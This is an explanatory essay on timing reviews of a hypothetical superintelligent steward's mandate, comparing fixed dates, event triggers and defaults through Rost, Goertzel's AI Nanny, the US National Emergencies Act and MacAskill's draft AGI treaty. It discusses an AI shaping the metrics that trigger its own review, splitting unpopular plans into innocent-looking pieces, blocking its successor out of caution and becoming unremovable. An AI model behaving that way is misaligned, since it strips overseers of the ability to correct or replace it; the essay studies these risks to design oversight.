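# When to review a superintelligent steward's mandate: fixed dates or measured change

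## What a steward's mandate is and how the time of its review can be set

A steward is an aligned superintelligent system that holds governing authority on behalf of people. Superintelligent means that it outperforms any person or human institution at most kinds of intellectual work, and aligned means that it tries to do what the people it serves want it to do. No such system exists. If people ever appoint one, they will have to write its mandate, which is the grant of authority with its scope, limits and term, and decide when to review it. A review is a human decision to renew, change or end the mandate. The rule that sets its time can specify a date, a measured change in AI or in society, or a combination of the two. Existing proposals differ widely. One design for an "AI Nanny" has a term of 200 years, while a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill combines an event with a final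 date.

### Rost's five conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a mandate of this kind closely enough to test it. His subject is political theory. Theories of government, he argues, take for granted that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways, and he asks which parts of those theories fail once that stops being true. For the test he defines "bounded superintelligent authority" by five conditions, all of which must hold:

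1. An artificial system holds a defined role in a multi-level structure of government, and its cognitive capabilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of the matters that governing involves.
2. A constitution confines its authority to a stated domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties.
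3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, through override mechanisms that the constitution specifies.
5. Reauthorization is mandatory and periodic.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, since without that much alignment the rest would be moot.

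Periodic reauthorization is useful even if the role can be dissolved at any time. Someone has to propose dissolving it, against habit and against whoever gains from the arrangement. When reauthorization is compulsory, the question comes up without anyone having to raise it.

Rost writes almost nothing about the timing of that reauthorization. He names no interval, no event that would bring the decision forward, and no consequence if the decision never comes. "Periodic" suggests fixed dates, and the one term of office he discusses had a fixed maximum length. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitutional order and no power to alter it. Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost does not credit the six-month limit alone. The dictator also had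 only a modest advantage over his fellow citizens, lived among people who expected him to step down, and faced political consequences if he refused. All three conditions would be harder to meet with a superintelligent steward.

Few authors have written about when to review a superintelligent steward's mandate, and Rost observes that no established literature directly addresses such a role. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from related cases, including emergency powers, AI developers' rules for repeating safety tests, a central bank's unemployment threshold, export limits on chips, and capital rules for banks. None of these involved a superintelligent agent.

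### The objection about shaped measures

Part of Rost's analysis of legitimacy also bears on the timing of review. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. On that view, citizens need not understand how a steward reasons, provided they can judge its record. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to a legitimate steward, but he sees two obstacles. The steward may change the world so much that nobody can say how things would have gone without it. And a steward that models the world better than its overseers do can predict and influence the measures they will use to judge its record. He adds that the steward may be the only party able to tell whether a measure still captures the value it stands for, in which case its overseers lack the abilities they need to check it.

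An event-triggered review depends on a metric. If unemployment above a set level triggers a review, a steward that can influence unemployment can also influence when it is reviewed, even without intending to. A steward that works honestly to keep people in jobs will also keep unemployment below that level, and a review that people wanted for other reasons will not take place. A fixed date prevents this influence over the timing, because it arrives regardless of what the steward does. But the reviewers will still look at figures on that date, and Rost's objection applies fully to those figures.

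The strength of the objection is uncertain. It is a conceptual argument, unsupported by any case of a system that did this to its overseers, and it depends on a very wide gap in ability between the steward and the people reviewing it. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might make understandable, from reasoning that no human mind could follow. He grants that his verdict on legitimacy changes substantially if the steward's reasoning turns out to be only opaque. The assumption that the steward is aligned also weakens the charge of deliberate manipulation, although reviewers who cannot verify its alignment would have to plan for manipulation anyway.

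### Why the calendar is in doubt

Setting a fixed date for review is a problem because the amount of change before then may vary enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest argument for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think it likely that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, measured at the average rate of the last hundred years.

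Their reasoning starts from the supply of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the effort AI systems could contribute grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold each year while the computing power available to run it rises 2.5-fold. They expect AI research effort to match the human total within two decades, and possibly much sooner. After that, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. Even in their conservative case, where training runs can get no larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade after parity.

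More researchers do not yield progress in proportion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse put the numbers through a standard model from growth economics:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S the research effort, A the level of technology already reached, and α a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, reflects the waste when many people work in parallel. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, reflects how ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When S grows at a steady 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of λ × 4% / β, or 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then rise by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. After ten years, research effort must be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times, its original level. The conservative case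 supplies ten million times the original effort, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

One objection is that research needs laboratories, clinical trials and machines as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average over fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow drug trials, and that abundant thought would greatly improve the design of scarce experiments. They then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits. That allowance is a judgment, but a variant of the model gives it some support. If physical inputs make up 30% of research effort and do not grow, cognitive effort has to grow about 43% faster than before to sustain the same pace.

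A footnote contains a more damaging doubt, credited to the economist Phil Trammell. If researchers do the easily divided tasks first, the remaining work has to happen in sequence, and extra researchers add less and less. In a model based on this assumption, the same ten million-fold increase gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up from 1.5%. The margin shrinks from a factor of thousands to almost nothing, even though the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's words, the case then "no longer seems clear". The conclusion therefore depends on how research responds to increases in effort far larger than any yet observed. It also depends on AI reaching parity, on the world not agreeing to slow down, and on a decade that begins after parity, perhaps some years later.

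Someone drafting a mandate has a problem even if they don't believe the forecast, because the pace of change during the term could be the present one or ten times that, and nobody can say which. A term of T years at k times the present pace contains as much change as k × T years at the present pace. The last row below uses the conservative case's figure of three hundred years of change in a decade.

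| Pace of change, compared with today | Change within a five-year term | Term that holds five years of change |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 15 years | 20 months |
| 10 times | 50 years | 6 months |
| 30 times | 150 years | 2 months |

At ten times the usual pace of change, a legislature that granted a five-year mandate would next review it after the equivalent of 50 years. To keep reviews five years' worth of change apart, it would have to hold them every six months. This conversion is rough because the model tracks productivity, and one new kind of weapon may affect a steward that verifies arms treaties far more than a large body of new mathematics would.

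Shortening every term to six months as a precaution has drawbacks. If the pace of change stays ordinary, people will hold ten reviews in five years instead of one, each with little new to consider, and may start renewing the mandate without examining it. The pace can also change mid-term. Two ordinary years followed by three at tenfold speed would put 32 years of change into a five-year mandate. Above all, every review rule has a lead time, the time needed to detect a change, hold a review and act on its result, and this does not shrink when change speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and institutions will not accelerate along with technology. They give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must publish notice of an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial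 results. At tenfold speed, 150 days' worth of change would happen during a 15-day notice period. A parliament that needs three months to examine a mandate and does so every six months will spend half its time on the examination.

### Dates, events, and whichever comes first

A calendar-based review takes place on a date fixed in advance. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends such reviews for public bodies that use AI, for instance quarterly or semiannually, with incidents, near misses and model updates on the agenda each time. An event-triggered review takes place when a measured change reaches a set level. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar proposal, that governments and others agree in advance on a "trigger point" to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the moment when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.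 They argue that each advance may look modest on its own, so without a threshold agreed beforehand, people might never agree that something serious has happened.

Current AI law sets some reviews by date and others by event, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows where each approach leaves a gap. The paper examines AI systems that companies use only internally and can alter continuously, without the checkpoint of a product release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly self-review of each developer's safety framework, but neither law defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between those dates. The European Union's rules for the most capable models require a provider to reassess when capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as material.

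A mandate can set both a trigger based on measured change and a final date, with the review due at whichever comes first. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation certification, proposes nearly the same rule for governance documents in general. Under its version, a document should state the events that end its validity, the interval after which someone must revalidate it regardless of events, and the party responsible for starting the revalidation.

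Under this rule, a failed trigger delays review no later than the final date, but that limit is set in calendar years. If the final date is five years away and change happens at ten times the usual speed, a trigger that misses its event still leaves fifty years' worth of change without a review. The final date therefore has to be one that people could tolerate as the only safeguard. Drafters also have to decide whether an early review restarts the five-year period. If it does, a trigger that fires in year four, at a moment convenient for renewal, moves the next final date from year five to year nine.

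### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of an indicator, which is the quantity to be measured, and a threshold, which is the level at which a review is due. It also needs someone to measure the indicator, someone to declare that it has reached the threshold, and a stated consequence. An AI developer's safety framework can define the threshold exactly without saying what the developer must do when it is reached. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in these frameworks, uses a codebook with separate categories for the trigger and threshold, the method of evaluation, the role of third parties, and the action that a given result requires of the developer.

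Rost describes an example from the European Union, although he uses it for a different purpose. Under the Lisbon Treaty, national parliaments can object that a draft EU law deals with matters better left to member states. The indicator is the number of votes behind these objections, and the threshold is one third of the allotted votes within eight weeks. Reaching it triggers a "yellow card", which obliges the European Commission to review its proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments passed the threshold for the first time, over a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments did not support it, and did not accept the parliaments' objection. It could also have kept the proposal, because a yellow card only requires the Commission to review its own work. A steward's mandate would have the same flaw if a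 trigger fired on time but made the steward the one to review it.

The choice of indicator also determines which changes go unnoticed. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes three kinds of trigger for AI models already in use, with thresholds it labels illustrative. A capability trigger responds to a jump in benchmark scores, a marked change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability, and it leads to a full re-evaluation. A drift trigger responds to gradual change in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and leads to updated documentation. A component trigger, included because many changes happen outside the model itself, leads to a logged disclosure within a set time. Component triggers matter for a steward because it could gain a great deal of practical power through new tools, more running copies or wider access to other systems without any change in its test scores.

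MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger point has an indicator and a threshold, but it leaves much else open. The threshold is half the labour of machine-learning researchers, which an auditor could count in hours, in tasks or in the value of results, and would get different dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say who would do the counting, who would announce the outcome or what anyone would then have to do. These omissions are reasonable because they offer the idea in passing, as an aid to awareness, but a mandate would have to settle each of these points.

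One body should measure the change and another should declare that it has crossed the line. A statistical office can publish a figure past the line while the minister responsible for declaring it waits for next month's figure, which uses up lead time. The harder problem is keeping the measuring agency independent of the steward. An agency that takes its data and methods from the steward is in practice publishing the steward's report on itself. According to Rost, a central bank can explain itself poorly and still answer to legislators who have staff economists and can replace its leadership, so the other checks hold when one is weak. But every check on a steward depends on the overseers' own ability to evaluate what it does, so if that ability declines, all the checks weaken together.

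### The default

The default determines whether the mandate continues or lapses if people do not hold the review, or hold it and reach no decision. AI governance today tends strongly towards continuation. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, no current AI governance instrument specifies when its claims expire, which the paper calls "implicit permanent validity". *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends sunset and review clauses because obsolete rules otherwise persist through inertia.

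A missed review does far more damage if the mandate continues by default than if it lapses. Suppose that reviews fall due every five years and a deadlocked parliament misses one. If the mandate continues, the steward governs for ten years between human decisions, and if change happens at ten times its usual speed, those ten years contain a century of change. Anyone who wants the mandate to continue, including the steward, only has to delay the review. If the default is lapse, the mandate ends on the due date unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it. Losing the steward's services in the meantime may do harm, but people can vote to restore them, whereas they may be unable to reverse decisions the steward made during an unreviewed term. If the mandate continues by default, has no final date, and is reviewed only when an indicator changes, it becomes permanent if that indicator never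 moves.

Letting the mandate lapse unless it is renewed works less well the more successful the steward has been. Rost expects the routine work of a superior authority to gradually displace the institutions beneath it. After some years, the steward may be the only one able to verify the treaties or monitor the risks, and a parliament that faces sudden loss of the service will renew at the last minute on whatever terms are available. A default between lapse and renewal would reduce the pressure. The steward could keep its monitoring duties for a few months but lose the power to issue new directives, which would give people time to decide without giving the steward a full term. Human institutions would still have to stay capable of taking the work back, and pay for that capacity in all the years when they did not need it.

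## Fixed dates: the 200-year AI Nanny and six-monthly reviews of US emergencies

A fixed date is the simplest limit on a steward's term. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Goertzel (2011), proposes one 200 years away. The steward would keep the world safe while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans advance technology faster than anyone can foresee. It would then hand over control. Nobody has built such a machine, so evidence on how well fixed dates restrain exceptional power has to come from human offices. The United States has decades of it, because a 1976 law requires Congress to consider every six months whether each national emergency should end.

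### The AI Nanny

Goertzel argues that as technology advances, small groups can do more harm with less money and skill, and governments fall further behind in monitoring them. He thinks it is impracticable to halt technology and undesirable to suppress it permanently or for very long. He also thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that people could trust to launch a good Singularity. So he would build the Nanny first and give it a limited term.

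The Nanny would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its designers would program it with goals that include:

- a strong inhibition against modifying those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own intelligence;
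- an instruction to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common resources;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance;
- a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

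Goertzel calls 200 "a somewhat arbitrary number", inserted for convenience of discussion. The phrase "within 200 years" seems to allow an early handover, but he accepts that if someone solved the problem after only 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. He recommends patience, since life under a working Nanny would be pleasant. If the 200 years pass without a solution, he suggests launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years more, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control, but he does not say who would decide this.

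His later paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), leans towards such a condition. It describes a Nanny that would delay the Singularity until humanity more fully understands how to bring it about in a positive way, or else prevent it for ever. The online forum LessWrong, in its entry on the idea, lists three options for when the Nanny would end: at a predetermined time, under predetermined conditions, or never.

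The AI Nanny's term ends after 200 years, with no review before or at that date. Control then passes from one machine to another without a human vote. Goertzel's whole answer is "Oops" when he considers someone spotting a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

The inhibition against unpopular actions gives people something like a standing veto, but this would be a weak way to make up for the problem, as the commenter jimrandomh explained when Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on LessWrong. Whether people object to an action depends a good deal on its presentation, which the Nanny would control. It could also divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. After some decades of good service, most people might trust it so much that they objected to nothing.

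### The Nanny and its successor

The same commenter noticed that two of the Nanny's goals conflict. It must prevent threatening technologies, and it must hand the world over to an AI more intelligent than itself. A more intelligent AI is a threatening technology, and nobody can develop one without research and prototypes, so a Nanny that thoroughly prevented such technologies would have no AI to hand over to in year 200.

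Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that Goertzel probably meant only unauthorized or unsupervised research. That removes the contradiction, but it makes the Nanny the licensing authority for its own replacement. Goertzel regards the saying that power corrupts as a statement about human psychology, and sees no reason why a machine built to pursue certain goals would drop them for selfish ones. Even if he is right, a half-finished successor really would be dangerous, and a Nanny with no wish to stay in office could refuse permission for one prototype after another out of caution. Goertzel's account of how the Nanny would notice someone building a machine smarter than itself makes this more likely. He compares it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps, and such a supervisor would miss very little of the work on its successor.

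The other main objection is that a safe Nanny would be no easier to build than the system it is meant to wait for. According to LessWrong's entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning superintelligent systems that reliably act for human benefit. Vladimir Nesov went further in the forum discussion, writing that the usual difficulties apply with similar force to a Nanny and that its builders must also make it carry out one specific wish.

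Goertzel had already addressed a version of this objection in his essay, calling it "wholly implausible". A Friendly AI that keeps improving itself has to preserve its goals through every redesign, which raises deep philosophical and technical problems, and its builders cannot know much about a mind massively more intelligent than their own. The Nanny avoids both difficulties by staying roughly as it is. He considers building it a very large science and engineering project, perhaps achievable in a couple of decades.

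Goertzel has a point about self-improvement, but as jimrandomh observed, a machine that never alters itself can still drift from its original purpose, because the terms in its goals change meaning as the world changes. A goal about "involuntary human death" might need reinterpreting once people can copy their minds, which Goertzel hopes to do. He concedes that nobody can specify the goals perfectly, and relies on the Nanny's openness to correction. But jimrandomh saw that openness as a security hole, since people can also talk a machine out of a correct interpretation.

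This dispute affects how long the term should be. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny could build most of a Friendly AI at the same time, so there would be little reason to wait. If Goertzel is right, the term should last as long as it takes to get from a safe Nanny to a Friendly AI. Nobody can estimate that interval, and Goertzel does not claim to.

### Whether a slowed world suits a fixed date

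Setting a review date in advance causes trouble when the pace of change is unknown, but the AI Nanny seems to be an exception. It is not allowed to raise its own intelligence rapidly, and it stops people from developing the technologies most likely to cause upheaval. If both restraints hold, neither the Nanny nor its surroundings can change much more before the review date than the people who set it expected.

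The restraints still allow substantial change, however. Goertzel borrows the word "Surge" for the restrained advance that the Nanny would allow, and he would instruct the Nanny to work towards ending disease, scarcity and involuntary death. Success would transform families, work, inheritance and politics within a few generations, even with no superintelligence beyond the Nanny itself. The limit on the Nanny's own intelligence applies only to rapid change. A capability that grew by 2% a year, which few people would call rapid, would be about 52 times its original size after 200 years.

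Even at an ordinary pace of change, 200 years is a long time to leave a mandate unrevised. People writing a mandate in 1811 to last until 2011 would have known nothing of photography, antibiotics or computers.

A more serious weakness is that a fixed schedule matches the pace of change only while the Nanny succeeds in suppressing AI development. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give reasons to doubt that anyone could do this for long. They expect that, whatever others agreed, some countries would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a person's, once its value became obvious. They also expect that monitoring would be next to impossible, because AI research involves nothing like a nuclear test, which foreign instruments can detect. They report that a workshop of a dozen specialists failed to agree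 on tests that would distinguish progress towards AGI from ordinary software.

Their argument concerns human governments. The Nanny would have far better surveillance, but it would still need to know what to look for. Suppose it held change to today's pace for 50 years, then lost control of it, and change ran ten times as fast for the remaining 150. The handover date, chosen to allow 200 years of change at today's pace, would arrive after the equivalent of 1,550, so it would be most wrong when people most needed to intervene.

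A fixed date is also a poor fit for the purpose of the wait. People need to learn how to build a safe successor before the handover, and no one can schedule that discovery. If they found a solution in year 20, as in Goertzel's example, the date would be 180 years late even if the world at large had changed at a steady, expected pace.

A slowed world suits fixed review dates better than a fast one, but it hardly supports a single date two centuries away, because it would also make frequent reviews unusually easy. A parliament that needed a year to examine the Nanny's record could do so every ten years, confident that little would change during the review. Slow government institutions would be adequate here, though they would struggle to keep up with a steward in a fast-changing world. In the forum discussion, jimrandomh thought a time-limited ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard,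 but only for a shorter period, as a step in development and testing.

### Rome's six months

The Roman dictatorship had a much shorter limit, six months. A dictator was meant to leave office when he finished the task that justified his appointment, as Cincinnatus did. If the task dragged on, or he claimed that it had, the limit ended his term without anyone having to vote him out.

The fixed end date protected the Roman republic only as long as the dictator could not get it changed. In 82 BC Sulla became dictator without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life. Both had armies behind them, and the Romans had no way to enforce the old limit against a dictator stronger than they were.

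### The duty to consider ending an emergency

Before 1976, American emergency powers rarely had an end date. Ordinary laws contain these powers, but they take effect only when the president declares a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) reports that a Senate committee counted some 470 such provisions in 1973. It also notes that an emergency's length is by nature unknown, which makes it hard to set an end date at the start. The first emergency declared this way, over shipping in 1917, ended when Congress passed a law in 1921. Some later ones stayed in force.

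By the early 1970s, Congress had lost track of the exceptional powers it had allowed. Senators set up a committee to study what would happen if they ended the one emergency they knew about, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee discovered that four emergencies were in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The other three concerned a banking crisis, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and trade controls in 1971.

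The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the existing emergencies and set a schedule for reviewing future ones. Within six months of a declaration, and in every six-month period afterwards, each House of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that its members were "consciously and deliberately forcing" themselves "to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

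The Act also set a fast timetable, so that opponents could not bury a resolution in committee or talk it to death:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Committee in the first chamber reports | 15 days |
| First chamber votes | 3 days |
| Committee in the second chamber reports | 15 days |
| Second chamber votes | 3 days |
| If the texts differ, a joint committee reports | 6 days |
| Both chambers vote on the joint text | 6 days |

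That makes 36 days if the chambers agree on a text and 48 if they do not, excluding the time needed to appoint the joint committee. This is a short lead time, but the deadlines have no explicit enforcement mechanism, and either chamber can vote to set most of them aside.

The six-monthly duty was honoured for about a year. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in two consecutive six-month periods to consider the emergency over Iran, which President Carter had declared in November 1979. Each time, the committee's leaders wrote to the president that ending the emergency was not warranted. Its chairman, Frank Church, had also chaired the special committee whose draft shaped the Act, so he had more reason than most to care about the duty. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting after that to discuss ending any emergency until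 a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–06. The House set aside the attempt to bring the resolution to the floor.

For the Iran emergency alone, that gap covers about fifty six-month periods. Successive presidents kept the emergency in force for more than forty years.

The Congressional Research Service says that, in practice, both chambers of Congress appear to treat the six-month period as an opportunity to vote if someone introduces a resolution, rather than an obligation to vote. Mazzoli had described it as a requirement. The duty became optional without being repealed because missing a review had no effect on the emergency.

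Meanwhile the emergencies accumulated. On 1 February 2019, 30 of the 51 emergencies counted by the Congressional Research Service were still in effect, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists (2019). By October there were 34 in effect, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported in a later article. Read literally, the Act would then require each chamber to consider 68 terminations a year, enough that even a conscientious legislature might well start approving them in batches.

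Without a proper examination, we can't tell whether Congress agreed with the emergencies or wasn't paying attention. Congress might have kept most of them, since all but three of the 34 fell under the law that allows presidents to impose economic sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and many of those sanctions had wide support. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Congress that presidents of both parties had used emergency powers to pursue long-term policies when Congress opposed them or failed to act. Congress should have used the six-monthly reviews to check for this.

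Congress returned to the subject mainly because of a contested use of the power, not because a six-month review was due. President Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to build a wall on the southern border, and members introduced several resolutions against the declaration in the same Congress. Some eighty six-month periods had passed without prompting this kind of scrutiny.

### Renewal, vetoes and stopped clocks

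By then it had become much harder to end an emergency. Under the original Act, a majority in both chambers could end one without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chadha* that Congress could not cancel executive actions in this way, and in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference, because a president who disagreed with Congress would produce an impasse under either procedure. That is hard to accept, because under the original procedure the majority vote would have ended the emergency.

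As of February 2025, Congress had never used the Act to end an emergency over a president's objection. Both chambers voted twice in 2019 to terminate the border emergency, but President Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. Members had submitted 16 termination resolutions under the Act by February 2025. Congress took some action on 13 and enacted one, which President Biden signed in 2023 to end the COVID-19 emergency.

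Under the Act, an emergency also lapses on its anniversary unless the president notifies Congress, in the 90 days beforehand, that it will continue. Lapse is therefore the default, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, can prevent it by sending that notice. Congress is supposed to consider ending the emergency every six months, but there is no consequence if it does nothing.

Legislators can also change how the deadlines are counted. Each chamber makes its own rules, so it can switch off the fast timetable by an ordinary vote, as the House did in 2019 for any further resolutions against the border emergency during that Congress. In March 2025 the House declared that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end emergencies declared on 1 February of that year in connection with new tariffs. As a result, the committee's fifteen days never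 began. Allies of the person under review may therefore be able to put off a fixed date even when that person cannot.

### Dates that take effect by themselves

Some American emergency powers have ended on time. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which let the president impose certain wage and price controls, expired automatically in 1974. Extending the controls would have required a new law from Congress, which is harder than sending a notice and which the president could not do alone. In 2019, a Senate bill with 18 Republican cosponsors would have similarly required congressional approval for emergency declarations to continue. It exempted emergencies under the sanctions law, so it would have covered only three of the 34 then in force.

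Automatic expiry does not guarantee a thorough review, though. In the forum discussion of the Nanny, Richard Kennaway pointed to the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure. It expires every year, and every year Parliament renews it. Kennaway took this as typical of temporary arrangements. A government that depends on the revenue cannot seriously consider letting the tax lapse, and a society that depended on a steward for its food and medicine would be in the same position. Still, constant renewal does not prove that the votes are a formality. Parliament changes the tax's rates and allowances even though it never abolishes the tax, and the annual deadline gives members a regular occasion to do so. Reviewers could likewise narrow a steward's mandate or withdraw one of its powers while renewing the rest. A better test of whether a review has become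 a formality is whether the terms ever change against the office-holder's wishes.

A fixed date can thus guarantee that authority ends, provided that it expires without a further decision and that someone other than the steward controls renewal. A date can also guarantee an occasion for a vote, but it can't ensure that those voting examine the question closely, and the US requirement for six-monthly reviews did not ensure that Congress met to hold them.

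An expiry date also has to bind whoever holds the power. When the wage controls lapsed, officials lost the legal authority to enforce them, and courts could have stopped any who tried. Goertzel's Nanny would control the robots and the surveillance, so no outside body could remove it in year 200. Its departure would depend entirely on the goal its designers gave it, and on that goal keeping its meaning for two centuries.

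## An event with a final date: MacAskill's draft AGI treaty and intelligence explosion convention

Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience, since nobody can say how long it will take to design a safe successor to the Nanny. MacAskill was unsure when powerful AI would arrive, so he tied his deadline to its arrival. His draft treaty sets up an international project to build AGI on interim terms. Definitive terms must follow within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. His second proposal has no final date. Governments would hold a convention as soon as experts judged that AI progress had passed an agreed point.

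### The draft treaty

The treaty is an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a normal publication, and as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". In a footnote to the forum copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says he has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI improving its own software will have muted effects and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. The draft is not finished law, but it is concrete enough to test on examples.

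The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and eight other founding members would share 15%. The rest would be reserved or for sale. Votes would be allocated in proportion to equity. Most decisions would require a simple majority, and major ones, including amendments to the treaty, would require two-thirds. Companies would do the development work under contract.

MacAskill defines AGI as a system or collection of systems "capable of doing essentially all economically useful tasks that human beings can do", and of doing them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AI has met this definition. The draft does not specify who sits on the committee, or what happens if the members miss the deadline for definitive arrangements. It also provides for only one review, because the members don't have to reopen the definitive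 arrangements later.

The treaty governs a project run by people, not a steward, but several of its features would suit a steward's mandate, including its explicitly interim status and its rule of "whichever comes sooner". MacAskill's wider proposal also includes means of enforcement that Goertzel's Nanny lacked. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has created AGI.

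The draft treaty's event, the arrival of AGI, would not suit a steward's mandate. A steward already outperforms people at most intellectual work, so AGI would probably have arrived before it took office, and any doubt would be about manual work. People drafting a mandate would need an event that could still happen during the term, such as a large increase in the steward's abilities or in the share of public decisions it makes.

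### AGI in 2030, in 2042, or still in dispute

If AGI arrives in 2030 and the committee recognises it, the members must make definitive arrangements by 2035, and the 2045 date does not apply. If AGI arrives in 2042, the five-year period would end in 2047, so the 2045 date applies and the members have only three years.

In the third case, experts still disagree in 2045 about whether AI has crossed the threshold. Some think it did so years ago, and others point to jobs that people still do more cheaply. The members have to make definitive arrangements that year anyway.

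The final date therefore protects against a declaration that comes late or never comes. How much it protects depends on when AGI really arrives:

| AGI arrives | Deadline if the committee recognises it | Deadline if it never does | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |
| 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2045 | None |
| 2042 | 2045 | 2045 | None |

A dispute does the most damage if AGI comes soon, when governments have had the least time to prepare. If AGI arrived in 2030 and no declaration followed, the interim terms would stay in force for another 15 years. At ten times the present pace, those 15 years would bring 150 years' worth of change.

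The five years run from the development of AGI, not from the committee's finding, which reduces the reward for stalling. If the committee concluded in 2033 that AI had crossed the line in 2030, the deadline would still be 2035. But if it reached that conclusion in 2036, the deadline would already have passed, and the draft has no provision for this. The treaty could set a minimum negotiating period, perhaps a year, after any late finding.

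MacAskill's definition makes a late finding quite likely. Plumbing and nursing are economically useful tasks, so on a literal reading AI would have to do them more cheaply than people before it counted as AGI. The project might have a system that surpassed every living scientist well before then. MacAskill acknowledges his bar is much higher than some people's. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, defines AGI less strictly, as performance as good as that of the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, with no condition about cost. AI could meet one definition years before the other, and committee members who wanted different outcomes could each cite one of them.

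### Five calendar years after AGI

Even if the committee acts at once, the five years would bring 50 years' worth of change at ten times the present pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one way this could happen. AI systems might become dramatically more capable through better software alone, without waiting for new chip factories. In the treaty note, MacAskill includes an economy that doubles every year among the possibilities that would make governments take an intelligence explosion seriously. After five years of such growth, the economy would be 32 times larger, an increase that takes about 117 years at 3% a year.

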